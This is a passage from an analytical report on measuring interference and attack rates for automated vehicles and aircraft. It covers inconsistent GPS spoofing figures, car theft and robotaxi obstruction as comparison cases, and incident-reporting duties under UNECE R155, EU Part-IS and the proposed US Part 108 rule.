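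Those figures are much less consistent. Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quotes IATA's director general as saying that spoofing incidents rose by 500% from 2023 to 2024. A year later, IATA reported that spoofing had risen by 193% and jamming by 67% from 2023 to 2025. If 2023 counts as 100, these figures put spoofing at 600 in 2024 and 293 in 2025. Spoofing may have halved, or IATA may have revised its 2023 figure or received reports from a different group of airlines. The automatically recorded rate of GPS losses barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so it does not show which explanation is right.

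EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. It also reports a separate working group's estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month, about 24 times ICAO's monthly average of events. Both figures may be right because one event can affect many flights, but an assessor who used the number of events as the number of affected flights would greatly underestimate how many flights were affected.

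Authorities also have gaps in their own monitoring. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all jamming, spoofing and similar threats in real time. The FAA had also not set procedures for sharing and reporting information with partners outside the federal government, except within existing working groups. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the report's recommendations on the FAA's behalf.

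An error in a learned component would be even harder to count. A receiver registers the loss of its signal, but when a detector misses a stop sign, the vehicle can record the miss only if something else, such as a map, shows that the sign should be there.

IATA considers military forces the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and many of the worst-affected areas lie near conflict zones, so airliners there may not be the intended targets. The number of incidents therefore depends heavily on where wars and tensions are, which a feasibility rating for the jammer would not reflect. A worldwide average would understate the risk on a route past a conflict zone and overstate it elsewhere.

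### Car theft and obstructed robotaxis

Car theft is a useful comparison case because it is likely to be reported. Owners notice that the car has gone, and they usually need a police report to claim on their insurance. Dividing reported thefts by the number of registered cars also gives a theft rate. In some electronic thefts, thieves relay the radio signal from a key inside the owner's home to the car outside, which then unlocks and starts as if the key were present.

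It is harder to establish how a car was stolen than that it was stolen. Suppose a region has 4,000 car thefts a year, and police find out how the thief got in for half of them. If 1,200 of those 2,000 thefts were electronic, the true number of electronic thefts could be anywhere from 1,200 to 3,200. A count of robotaxi crashes by cause would have the same problem if investigators established the cause of only half.

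Car theft can show how quickly criminals adopt a technical method once someone sells a tool for it, because the tool removes the need for expertise, as a ready-made patch design would. But a car thief gets a car worth thousands, while someone who puts a patch on a stop sign usually gains nothing they can sell. Theft rates could therefore help predict attacks that stop delivery vehicles so thieves can empty them, but they are little help in predicting attacks on passing cars.

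People who obstruct robotaxis are closer to the attackers who might use a patch, since they already want to interfere with automated vehicles. One example is the man in Denver who traps Waymo cars with traffic cones. His case shows why incidents and attackers need separate counts. Suppose a city records 35 obstructions in a year, 30 by one person and one each by five others. If the first person moves away, incidents fall by 86%, but five of the six attackers remain.

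Records of obstruction could help estimate the share of attackers who choose an adversarial method, which is one factor in the number of attempts. If 100 independent attackers obstructed robotaxis and none used a patch, the rule of three would put that share at no more than 3%. This limit would be reliable only if the records included patch attacks. A company can see a cone or a person on its car's cameras and will probably record an obstruction, but if a patch makes the car stop, the company may record a software fault. Attackers who used patches would then be missing from the 100.

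### Reporting duties that could improve the data

Better estimates depend largely on what manufacturers and operators have to record. For cars, the main obligation comes from UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continually for attacks, including after customers have registered them. Manufacturers must also log data that help detect attacks and let investigators analyse attempted and successful ones. According to a summary of the requirements, The Art of Service's *UNECE WP.29 R155*, they must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year, with information on new attacks.

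The regulation could also allow an authority to compare the risk ratings given at approval with the attacks reported later. Manufacturers have to document their risk assessment and keep the approval documents available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. They also have to keep the assessment current, so the comparison would work only if they saved the earlier versions instead of overwriting them.

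Two features of the UNECE rules limit what authorities would find out about learned components. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer might decide that a sticker on a sign is not a cyber threat. In approval tests, authorities also check mainly, but not only, the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. A risk mistakenly rated as low is therefore less likely to get the test that would expose the mistake, as with the assurance levels in ISO/SAE 21434.

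In European aviation, the information security rules known as Part-IS require organisations to report incidents and vulnerabilities that could pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They must report within 72 hours of learning of the problem. Because the rules cover vulnerabilities, an airline can report a weakness before anyone exploits it, but authorities have to keep those reports separate from attacks when they count incidents.

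The proposed US Part 108 rule would also create reporting duties for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Crowell & Moring describe three kinds of cybersecurity incident that a drone operator would have to report to the FAA:

- loss of control of the drone
- unauthorised access to facilities, aircraft or cargo
- unauthorised access to networks, devices or data, whether or not it affects the flight

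The report would be due 96 hours after the incident occurred, even if the operator discovered it later. It would have to describe the incident, the weakness behind it and the corrective action. A crash caused by a misled detector could fall under the first category, but only if the operator recognised within that time that the crash was a security matter. If the drone stopped or changed course but remained under control, none of the categories would apply.

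According to Crowell & Moring, manufacturers' proposed duty to protect drones from unauthorised electronic interactions would not cover physical attacks or jamming. Manufacturers would also have to notify the FAA within ten days of any "identified hazard" in their drones. The proposal does not define "hazard", so a manufacturer could argue either way about whether a newly discovered adversarial patch is one.

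*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House was still reviewing the rule and that the FAA had a legal deadline of 7 December. The final version may differ from the proposal, but when the FAA reopened the consultation in January, it asked for comments on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves visible electronically, not on incident reporting.

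All these duties depend on someone recognising an attack, which is the weakest point for learned components. Saved sensor data could help. If a vehicle keeps the raw camera images whenever its detector disagrees with its map, engineers can search them for earlier examples of a new kind of patch months later, once researchers have described it. Reports would also need to include the software version and the total distance driven by vehicles using it, so that authorities could calculate an attack rate. By the rule of three, raising the share of attacks recognised from 1% to 10% would lower the upper bound on that rate as much as observing ten times as many trips without a recorded attack.
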